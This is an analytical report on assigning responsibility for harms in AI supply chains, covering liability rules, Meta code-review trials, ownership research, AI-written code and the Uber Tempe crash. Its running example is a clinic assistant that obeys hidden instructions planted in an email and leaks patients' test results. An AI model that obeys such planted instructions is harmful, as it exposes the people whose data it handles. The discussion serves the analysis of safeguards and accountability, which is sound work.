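| The integrator pays nothing | $0 | $20,000 | No |
| The four parties split every loss equally | $15,000 | $22,500 | No |
| Duty of care: the integrator pays the whole loss if it left out the step, and otherwise nothing | $60,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Full liability: the integrator pays every loss | $60,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

Both of the rules that work have weaknesses. Under a duty of care, someone has to define the right precaution, and a firm that has taken it has no financial reason to look for a better one. Under full liability, the integrator chooses its own precautions, so it would use a $5,000 filter if it found one that worked equally well. But the clinic would have no financial reason under this rule to keep test results away from the assistant.

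Neither rule has much effect on a party that can't pay. An integrator with $300,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so a 6% chance of a leak has an expected cost to it of at most $18,000, less than the price of the step. The volunteers who maintain the connector may have even less to lose.

A version of Holmstrom's problem also exists inside each firm. The engineer who would build the approval step does not personally owe the $1 million, and she may share any credit for preventing a leak with a dozen colleagues. A rule that makes the step profitable for the integrator will work only if managers give her a reason and the time to build it.

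*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that any party that does not bear a loss will invest too little in preventing it, and that current rules often place the loss on the wrong party. A human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step may be liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. In the clinic, that supervisor could be the receptionist who clicks "send". An approval step can thus prevent some leaks but also shift blame for the rest to the person least able to recognise them.

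### The cheapest cost avoider

To decide which party should bear a loss, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed choosing the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace inquiries into fault with simpler strict liability for such parties. He aimed to minimise the combined costs of injuries and efforts to avoid them, of spreading losses, and of administering the legal system.

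This suits cases like the clinic's, where any one of several precautions would be enough and paying for all of them may be wasteful. But the cheapest avoider is not always the party with the cheapest precaution. Changing the folder settings might cost the clinic $1,000, far less than the integrator's $20,000, but the clinic may not know that an email can contain hidden instructions, and finding out could cost much more than changing the settings.

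*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) mentions a distinction between the party best placed to weigh costs and benefits and the party best placed to act on the answer. Here, the integrator is better at weighing them, and the clinic can act more cheaply. Making the integrator liable could still produce the $1,000 solution, because the integrator would have a reason to tell the clinic which folders to close, or to ship the product with them closed.

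Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also find a flaw in the approach. Parties who don't know each other's costs cannot predict whom a court will choose, and each may hope that the other's precaution will protect them both. Suppose the integrator thinks a court is equally likely to choose it or the clinic. The approval step then saves it an expected $25,000 of the $50,000 at stake, which is still more than the step costs. Now suppose the clinic has a 30% chance of closing the folders anyway, even in the cases where the court would choose the integrator. The integrator's expected saving falls to $17,500, which is less than the step costs, so it leaves the step out. If the clinic reasons the same way, neither party takes precautions.

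They call this the tragedy of common safety. It resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that its cause is a legal rule designed to prevent free-riding. They would prefer to fine anyone who breaks a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows, because another party's care doesn't protect a rule-breaker from a fine. This remedy assumes an ideal regulator that industry has not captured.

Their examples mostly involve strangers who cannot talk beforehand, such as two bystanders on opposite sides of a river where someone is drowning. The clinic and the integrator have a contract and could settle the matter in one meeting. The problem is more likely to arise between the clinic and the connector's volunteers, who have no contract with each other.

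### Upstream, downstream or by role

Policymakers who agree that someone should pay, or at least have a duty, still disagree about who. Supporters of upstream responsibility argue that one repair to a model reaches every product built on it. Suppose a provider could spend $2 million on training that lowers the chance of a million-dollar leak by one percentage point in each of 1,000 applications. This would save an average of $10,000 per application and $10 million in total, but no single integrator would spend $2 million to save $10,000. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of preventing an agent from reproducing sensitive training data. A provider can do this more reliably within the model than many separate developers can with overlapping safeguards.

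The argument for downstream responsibility is that harm depends on how a model is used. A model that obeys a planted instruction does little damage in a grammar checker but a great deal in a mailbox full of test results. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that the developer and deployer of a single-purpose AI system can usually both foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further from the eventual harm. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might also restrict harmless uses that it could not tell apart from dangerous ones.

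The software industry group BSA would divide responsibility by role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* bases this on what each company knows:

- **Developers** know how they built the model, but generally not how others use it.
- **Integrators** know what they changed, but usually have little direct insight into how the model began or what deployers do with it.
- **Deployers** know the facts of the particular use and often deal directly with consumers, but they typically know little about the model's training.

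BSA argues that companies can carry out duties matched to this knowledge, and that such duties protect consumers better because they fall on whoever is best placed to deal with each risk. It points to privacy law, which in many countries treats a company that decides how to use personal data differently from one that processes the data on its behalf.

This is the most practical of the three positions, since no party controls everything. But BSA's members sell software, and the scheme protects them from duties concerning "things outside of their control". A company partly chooses what it controls. A provider that decides not to ask customers how they use its model will know less about those uses, and would have fewer duties under a scheme based on current knowledge. BSA also doesn't discuss who should pay when a company neglects its part, and if inaction is profitable, assigning roles without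 penalties won't change that.

Some risks also fall outside every role. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only in use. It therefore proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own obligations. The clinic and the integrator could then both be responsible for the same leak. This makes gaps in responsibility less likely, but it brings back some of the uncertainty about who will pay.

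The downstream and role-based positions seem stronger for prompt injection, because providers cannot fully remove the weakness from the model. The upstream argument is hard to rebut when only the provider can repair the flaw.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

These positions tend to treat a duty on one party as if it left everyone else's behaviour unchanged. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a model in which it does not. A generalist, such as a model provider, makes a technology with safety level β₀. A specialist, such as an integrator, then adapts it and can raise its safety to β₁. The product earns revenue of r × β₁, so customers pay more for safer products. The generalist receives a share δ of this, and the specialist gets the rest. Their profits are:

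generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how much safety costs each party, and the squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both parties. The parties then bargain over the revenue, and the generalist invests before the specialist does. If either party walks away, both earn nothing.

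Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the parties share revenue equally:

| Rule | Safety when the generalist finishes | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

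Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The generalist invests too, because it would lose revenue if final safety were only 0.25. Once a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which complies because it still makes a tiny profit and would earn nothing by walking away. The generalist gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The rule makes the product slightly less safe and eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit. Less than a third of that lost profit goes to the generalist. Most of the rest goes to higher costs, because one party doing all the safety work costs more than two sharing it.

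Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind backfires whenever both parties get part of the revenue and costs take this quadratic form. The rule must apply only to the specialist and require less safety than the market would produce without it. A regulator could make this mistake by setting the minimum slightly below current good practice. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, because final safety can't fall below the minimum.

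The danger grows with the generalist's bargaining power. In this example, minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 reduce safety if the generalist gets 20% of the revenue. The range begins at 0.375 if it gets half, and at about 0.3 if it gets 80%. The split may also change in response to the rule. In the paper's worked example, the two parties choose the split that maximises their combined profit. Under a minimum of 0.49, the generalist then takes almost 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

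Both parties earn more when the regulator sets suitable minimums for both. They might have agreed to these minimums privately, but the specialist would have been tempted to cheat. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist could invest only 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. Regulation makes the agreement credible, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for it. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the parties invested in performance as well as safety, and again found that some rules backfired and others benefited everyone.

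Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that customers pay for safety. If the harm falls on patients who had no say in choosing the product, extra safety may bring in no revenue, and without a rule neither firm would invest in it. A weak rule couldn't backfire then, because there would be no voluntary investment for it to reduce. The second is that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. If only the generalist can repair a flaw, the specialist would have to walk away, and the generalist would lose its revenue too.

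Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) treat cases with several wrongdoers as a separate topic in the economics of accident law, and models of AI supply chains also produce different results with more firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the provider can pay for additional safety training. Tsoy found no backfiring, since the firms invest less when the provider invests more, but total safety doesn't fall. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simple quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

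Even so, the provider in Tsoy's model may invest too little in safety. Its improvements benefit every customer, but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. The customers would collectively pay for more safety, yet each negotiates its own fee, so nobody arranges a joint payment.

Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes no one's investment or profit, because the provider raises its fees to cover the new risk. This seriously challenges the idea that changing who pays will change behaviour. However, the result depends on the parties being able to bargain over both fees and safety work, and the patients and the connector's volunteers have no such bargain with anyone. Liability for harm that nobody in the chain previously paid for can increase investment, though it also cuts profits, which reduces the incentive to invest. Neither Tsoy nor Laufer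 and colleagues tested their model on real companies, so the disagreement mainly shows that regulators should check how the other parties will respond to a rule.

### Power, secrecy and scattered control

In practice, bargaining power is often unequal. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, attribute this to unequal dependence between companies. A large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer's product may stop working without the provider. Providers usually offer smaller customers standard contracts, and they can change their terms or withdraw a service. The integrator therefore has little power to demand that a provider pay for leaks or disclose how often its model obeys planted instructions. As one would expect from such a relationship, the standard terms cap providers' damages.

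Secrecy also makes refusing responsibility cheaper. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies fail to pass on what they know about risks mostly because of commercial confidentiality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about companies' risk management is not public. If patients could prove their case only 30% of the time, the integrator's expected cost of leaving out the approval step would fall from $60,000 to $18,000, even under a clear duty of care, and including the step would no longer save the integrator money. A court could restore the incentive by awarding more than the actual loss, or by requiring the integrator to prove that it had taken the precaution.

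Cobbe and colleagues describe a deeper problem for any plan to make the right party pay. Software firms often used to combine other people's components into a product that they controlled. When a firm uses an AI service, the provider keeps the model on its own computers and retains control of it. Other companies may control the storage, data and tools, so typically nobody controls the whole chain.

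The chain can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a video service that detects a face and sends it to a separate recognition service, which may then alert a third. If no face appears, the companies behind the other two services are not involved. A contract or regulation that lists the parties in advance may therefore miss some of those involved in a particular harm. In data protection cases, the European Union's Court of Justice has dealt with this by holding several organisations responsible, each for the stages it influences. This is fair to each organisation, but it may leave nobody responsible for how the stages interact.

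According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent research, this complicates Calabresi's approach. The cheapest cost avoider is already hard to identify, and in some chains it may be impossible to tell which company, or combination of companies, caused a given output. The review therefore argues that rules aimed at a single party are unlikely to be enough. It also warns against regulating only the few large firms that appear in many chains, since they have the resources to shape the rules and keep smaller competitors out.

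The clinic's leak is not one of the impossible cases, because its four parties are known and anyone with access to the code and settings could establish which precautions were missing. Incentives should work best for harms like this, where a regulator can name the precaution and check for it before anything goes wrong. They are harder to design for harms like the sepsis model's failure after a dictation company's update, since the companies responsible for the model and the dictation software may not know about each other.

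## Does naming one engineer change what gets done?

The closest thing to a direct test is a set of randomised trials that Meta has run on its own engineers. The trials concern code review, in which another engineer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. Once at least one reviewer accepts the change, it goes on to further testing and then to users. The engineer who wrote the change can ask either a person or a whole team to review it.

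### A named reviewer for changes sent to a team

Meta's engineers often work in one shared repository, so a change may touch files owned by people its author has never met. The author may then simply send the change to the owners' team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that each team member would assume somebody else would review it.

An experiment in spring 2023 randomly divided 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When authors in one group sent a change to a team, the usual review process applied. In the other group, software also assigned the review to one person, picked at random from the three candidates it ranked highest. It ranked candidates mainly by how long they had spent reading the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they usually received.

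Naming a reviewer cut the time a change spent waiting for a reviewer or under review by 11.6%, not counting the time its author spent reworking it. The time reviewers spent reading each change did not differ significantly from before, so most of the saving probably came from shorter waits rather than hurried reading. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant slowdown for changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta now names a reviewer for every change that an author sends only to a team.

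This is better evidence than the laboratory studies because the participants were paid engineers doing their normal jobs, and whether they got a named reviewer was random. It also fits the seizure experiment, in which sharing responsibility mostly made people slower to respond. But Rigby and colleagues reported the time saved only as a percentage. If a change typically spent ten hours in review, naming someone would save about 70 minutes.

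However, besides assigning responsibility, the software found someone who probably knew the code, a task the team might otherwise have had to do itself. In an earlier trial, at least one of its top three candidates took part in 73% of reviews. The named person may also have paid more attention to a personal notification than to one sent to the whole team. A cleaner test would have compared assigning the review to a suitable person with only telling the team who was suitable.

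Code review is also unusual in that somebody is waiting for it. An author can't ship a change until someone accepts it, so they have a reason to chase the team for a review. Most of the reviews would presumably have happened eventually, so the trial could mainly measure how quickly they happened. Nobody is waiting for the clinic's integrator to add an approval step. Naming an owner might matter more for that step, because the work may otherwise never happen, or it might matter less, because nobody would notice if the owner did nothing.

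Rigby and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers caught more mistakes or whether fewer faults reached users. A quick review of a dangerous change may be worse than a slow one.

### An extra reviewer for risky changes

A later trial at Meta came somewhat closer to measuring safety. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a five-week study of 15,794 changes that an AI model placed in the riskiest 5%, based on its estimate of how likely each was to cause an incident after release.

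About half of the changes went through the usual process. For the others, the software named an additional reviewer. A warning appeared if the author tried to ship a change that was still risky without approval from that reviewer or another top candidate. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent repair, or resolve the risk by adding a plan for switching the change off safely.

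| Outcome | Relative change with the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Changes that ended below the risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Reviewers who commented | +5.63% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Time from first submission to shipping | +0.45% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No significant change |

These are all relative changes, and Paraspatki and colleagues gave no base rates. If 20% of the risky changes would have ended below the threshold anyway, the new process raised that share to about 22%, and if 50% would have, the share rose to about 55%.

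Authors abandoned more changes even though reviewers didn't reject more. Paraspatki and colleagues think authors became more cautious and withdrew changes in response to comments. Withdrawing those changes would be an improvement if they were dangerous, but some authors may have abandoned useful work or resubmitted it in another form.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the warning. Paraspatki and colleagues point out that authors often rework a risky change until its score falls below the threshold, so they no longer need the extra reviewer's approval. Naming a reviewer might therefore improve a change that the reviewer never reads, because the author wants to avoid the delay.

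A lower score may not mean safer code. An engineer might lower the score by adding a missing check, or by learning to write changes that the model scores lower but that are no safer. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a model's output and that improving it may not prevent incidents.

Their follow-up trial gives some reason to doubt that the reviewer caused the lower scores. Engineers had complained that the software often picked people who didn't know enough about the code, so a new version gave more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author. Over two weeks, the researchers compared the two versions on 5,372 changes, all with a named reviewer and the warning. Reviewers chosen by the new version made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes, but the share of changes ending below the threshold did not differ significantly.

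A better-matched reviewer was more active but did not measurably reduce the risk score. The warning may have caused most of the effect in the first trial. The follow-up could also have missed a modest benefit, because it was about a third as large and compared two reviewers rather than a reviewer with none. To separate the warning's effect from the reviewer's, Meta would have to give some authors only the warning and others only the reviewer.

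### Code ownership and defects

Research on code ownership has examined actual defects, though without assigning anyone at random. *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7, defining a minor contributor as anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component. Components with more minor contributors tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023) notes that this relationship remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for a component's size, complexity and amount of recent change.

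This could be because minor contributors know less about the code, or because nobody feels responsible for a component that dozens of people have edited. Bird and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation. They recommended that teams review minor contributors' changes more carefully and have those contributors discuss their plans with a main contributor.

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, found a similar relationship in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They studied individual files and folders because advice about whole components was hard to act on. They used a model based only on ownership measures to identify folders in which engineers had fixed at least one bug. About 76% of the folders it flagged had such a fix, and it flagged 60% of all the folders that did.

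Greiler and colleagues also point out that a component with hundreds of contributors may consist of files that each have a single clear owner. A composite AI system can have the reverse problem. The clinic's model, connector and application could each have a diligent owner while nobody owns the combination that leaks the test results.

Other studies disagree about how strongly ownership is related to defects. *Code Ownership* (2024) describes several that found a strong relationship and others that found little. It suggests that part of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement, since some researchers count changes and others count lines of code.

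Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, reviewed 79 papers and found that both code and data were public for only three. They then studied nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. Brightsquid is more like the clinic's suppliers than Microsoft is. Contrary to earlier research, the number of major contributors had a strong relationship with bugs. Neither the number of minor contributors nor the total number of contributors did.

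Even a consistent correlation would not show that giving code an owner prevents bugs. Difficult code involves more people and contains more mistakes, and a tight deadline can cause both. Greiler and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding bug fixes when they counted contributors, so a faulty file would not appear to have more contributors merely because many people had repaired it. They could not control for every other difference between files.

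In another trial at Meta, with 28,000 authors, Rigby and colleagues had the software move less busy reviewers up its list of suggestions. The top suggestion's workload fell by 18%, far less than the 73% predicted from historical data. When the least busy person lacked the right expertise, authors ignored the suggestion and chose someone further down the list. If an organisation names whoever has time, colleagues may still go to the expert.

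A more basic limitation is that these studies define an owner as someone who wrote much of the code. That person may never have accepted responsibility for it, while a manager can name an owner who has written none of it. The results are therefore better evidence for the effect of knowing the code than for the effect of naming an owner. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) extended the definition to include reviewing. According to *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023), it found more faults after release where developers had done little writing or reviewing. People may therefore learn enough to be useful owners if they actually read the code.

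### When a second checker adds little

Firms often add another check to improve safety, as Meta did for risky changes. If two reviewers work independently and each misses 20% of mistakes, only 4% get past both. But if each relies on the other and therefore misses 45%, about 20% get past both, which is no better than one careful reviewer and takes twice the work.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether more guards would make nuclear facilities safer. He warned that extra guards can all fail for the same reason, or one of them can be the thief. Guards may also slack off because they expect colleagues to keep watch, and managers who feel better protected may take greater risks. Sagan's argument implies that the value of backups depends on how people respond to having them, not that backups are useless.

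*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) tested this at a children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received an independent check. In more than 92% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the calculated dose and asking for agreement.

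When a double-check was required, doses that got a full check did not have significantly fewer errors than doses that got a partial check or none. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have asked for help when they had a doubt, so the second nurse knew what to look for. Nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general. The study provides little evidence about independent checks, because nurses rarely did them.

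*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), a simulation study by Douglass and colleagues, was more encouraging. It randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to use a single or a double check. All the pairs who double-checked noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33% and 9%, though that difference could have been due to chance. Nurses probably also check more carefully in a simulation than near the end of a busy shift.

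In code review, an engineer who sees that a colleague has already accepted a change is in a similar position to a nurse who has just heard the dose. There was a hint of this in the Meta trial of risky changes, where the number of people commenting rose by 5.63% but reading time rose by less than 1%, so each person may have read slightly less. Still, the total number of comments rose, so the additional reviewer was not simply approving changes automatically.

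A team can make a second check more independent by giving each reviewer a different job. At the integrator, one engineer could check which addresses the assistant can send mail to, while another tries to make it obey a planted instruction. Neither would then have reason to think the other had already done their job for them.

### When AI writes the code

A named reviewer also needs time to read, and AI tools have made that time much scarcer since Meta's 2023 trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. They reached the target in the tenth month, and by then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

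The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes in a period of the same length, and about 99 had no human review. The number of changes with some human review also rose, from about 89 to 211.

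The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers running out of attention than waiting for one another. If so, naming a reviewer would give the work to one person without giving that person more time. Naming reviewers didn't noticeably slow other reviews in Meta's 2023 trial, but it might at a company where everyone is already overloaded.

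An AI reviewer might also add to the bystander effect, because an engineer who sees that software has already examined a change may feel less need to read it closely. The study by He and colleagues cannot show whether this happened, because nearly everyone began getting automated reviews at about the same time as the extra work.

They did find that reviewers weren't especially careless with AI-written code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, although a security hole like the clinic's could remain for months without anyone reversing the change that caused it. The company also didn't choose its AI users or AI-written changes at random.

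Other recent studies suggest the pressure is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained that changes were larger and that authors were careless with their own submissions, and said the burden could lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review reported no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps partly because the most overloaded people are the most likely to try it.

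AI review can create work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that software maintainers' workload rose by about 14% after their projects adopted GitHub Copilot's automated reviewer. Contributors had responded by submitting more changes.

Naming an engineer does not guarantee that they evaluate the code themselves. If a named reviewer reads only the AI's summary, they accept responsibility for code they haven't seen. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) suggests that human developers may stay formally accountable while it becomes less clear who evaluates the code, since AI can write a change, point out its defects and propose the repair. Some of the developers surveyed expected to have to "review the AI review".

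Some evidence suggests that feeling accountable makes people check more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who saw themselves as accountable for a decision put more effort into verifying automated advice. However, an engineer may not feel accountable just because software has put her name next to a change, especially if it has put her name next to 50 others that week.

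Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found more code but fewer human review comments per line, with far fewer still for accounts that ran fleets of AI agents. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

One proposal is to test what the responsible people understand. Auditors would choose a piece of work and question its contributors for perhaps 90 minutes, without letting them use AI to compose answers. If the team failed, it would have to pause any release that depended on the work. Auditors would need to check only a sample. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of 17 passes in a row is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

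Bodkin and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require one person to understand the whole of a large project, so their proposal asks only that somebody on the team be able to explain each important part. This allows for the way people now build AI systems, but the original problem could return if everybody assumes that a colleague has studied the difficult part. A team could avoid this by deciding beforehand who will answer for each part, although the proposal does not require it. Bodkin and colleagues have not tested whether such audits would lead people to read more or just to prepare for interviews.

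### From one firm to several

The Meta trials all took place inside one company, where the software tracked who had worked on which files and could assign a review to any of those engineers. Reviewers could read the code and had the same employer as its author. The clinic has none of these advantages. It cannot assign a task to an engineer at the model provider, and the integrator can only write to a support address, which is much like sending a code change to a team.

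Findings from one large company do not always hold at another. Rigby and colleagues report that Microsoft shortened reviews by 14% to 21% by taking reviewers' workloads into account. Rigby and colleagues' own version did not significantly change review time, and Ericsson decided not to introduce a similar tool after testing it on 47 changes.

Naming someone could plausibly help more between firms than within them, because strangers at different companies find it easier to leave a problem to each other. It could also help less, because a named contact at the provider shares no manager with the integrator and may not be able to see the integrator's code. The trial by Rigby and colleagues did not test either possibility, and they found no earlier software-engineering research on the bystander effect beyond remarks that it might occur in code review.

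A website that hosts open-source software could test whether naming an engineer changes what gets done. It could send every report of a danger caused by combining two projects to both projects' general addresses. For half of these reports, it could also name one maintainer from each project and tell each who the other was. Researchers could then measure how long the danger lasted and whether anyone removed it, rather than how quickly somebody opened the report.

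## Does a named owner prevent harm or only take the blame?

Naming an engineer as owner also gives everybody someone to blame. Suppose the integrator makes one engineer the owner of the clinic's mail connector, gives her no say over the release date, and fires her after the leak. Naming her did not make the patients any safer, because she had no power to delay the release.

### The moral crumple zone

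Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when automated systems fail, the blame tends to fall on the human operator nearest the failure, even though that person had limited control. The operator acts like the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

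One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning also went silent when the nose was dangerously high and came back whenever they lowered it, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

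American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish thinks the certification rules encouraged this focus. An autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and nobody certified how the autopilot and pilot worked together. Under those rules, only the pilot could have failed. The clinic's receptionist could end up in the same position.

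Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and press coverage blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the machine by the time they became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident. Her argument rests on a few famous cases and their newspaper coverage, so it can't establish how often operators are blamed unfairly.

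### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. A few days later, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and charges against the operator were possible.

After a 20-month federal investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

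The case is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because the operator had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. In a test at the scene, a police officer could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. The officer knew where to look, but investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had more control in those seconds than the Air France pilots had in their confusing cockpit.

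However, the company had made it more likely that she would look away, and more dangerous if she did:

- Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.
- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. Its software would not brake hard once it judged a crash unavoidable, and left that to the operator.
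- It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.
- It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had those duties as well as his or her own.

People who watch a reliable machine for long periods tend to stop paying attention. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of this complacency. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

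Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and only the operator faced criminal charges. They charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which also notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that putting her in the car alone had made a crash inevitable.

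A court can reasonably punish an operator for streaming television while supervising a two-tonne test car. But her punishment can't have caused Uber's safety changes, because Uber made them before she was punished. By December 2018, when it resumed testing, Uber had put a second person back in each car, begun monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking system on. The operator had no power to make any of these changes. Uber more likely made them because of public pressure, the loss of its permission to test in Arizona and contact with the investigators.

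Uber arguably named an owner at the wrong level. The operator knew what her job was, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain her inattention. Nobody had the sole job of asking whether one person could do the operator's job for hours at a time, and the manager who came closest to having that role also ran the operation that benefited from having more cars on the road.

### Authority, information and time

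Supporters of named ownership can reply that Uber's operator never owned the risk in any useful sense. Porter and colleagues require that a person be able to carry out a task with the support they have. This suggests that the owner of the clinic's approval step must be able to change the application or hold back the release, and must know what the connector and model do. She also needs enough time to check, which the overloaded reviewers studied by He and colleagues often lacked.

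A more senior owner can have more authority but may know less about the system. An executive can delay a release but may never have heard of the mail connector, while the engineer who knows it best may have no power over the schedule. Cooper and colleagues note that people such as corporate officers may be accountable because of their position even when they are not directly responsible for a harm. Holding an officer accountable in this way makes sense if the officer's job is to make sure the engineer has what she needs. The integrator could then have two owners, an engineer who must test the assistant as a whole and a director who must fund the test or explain in writing why not.

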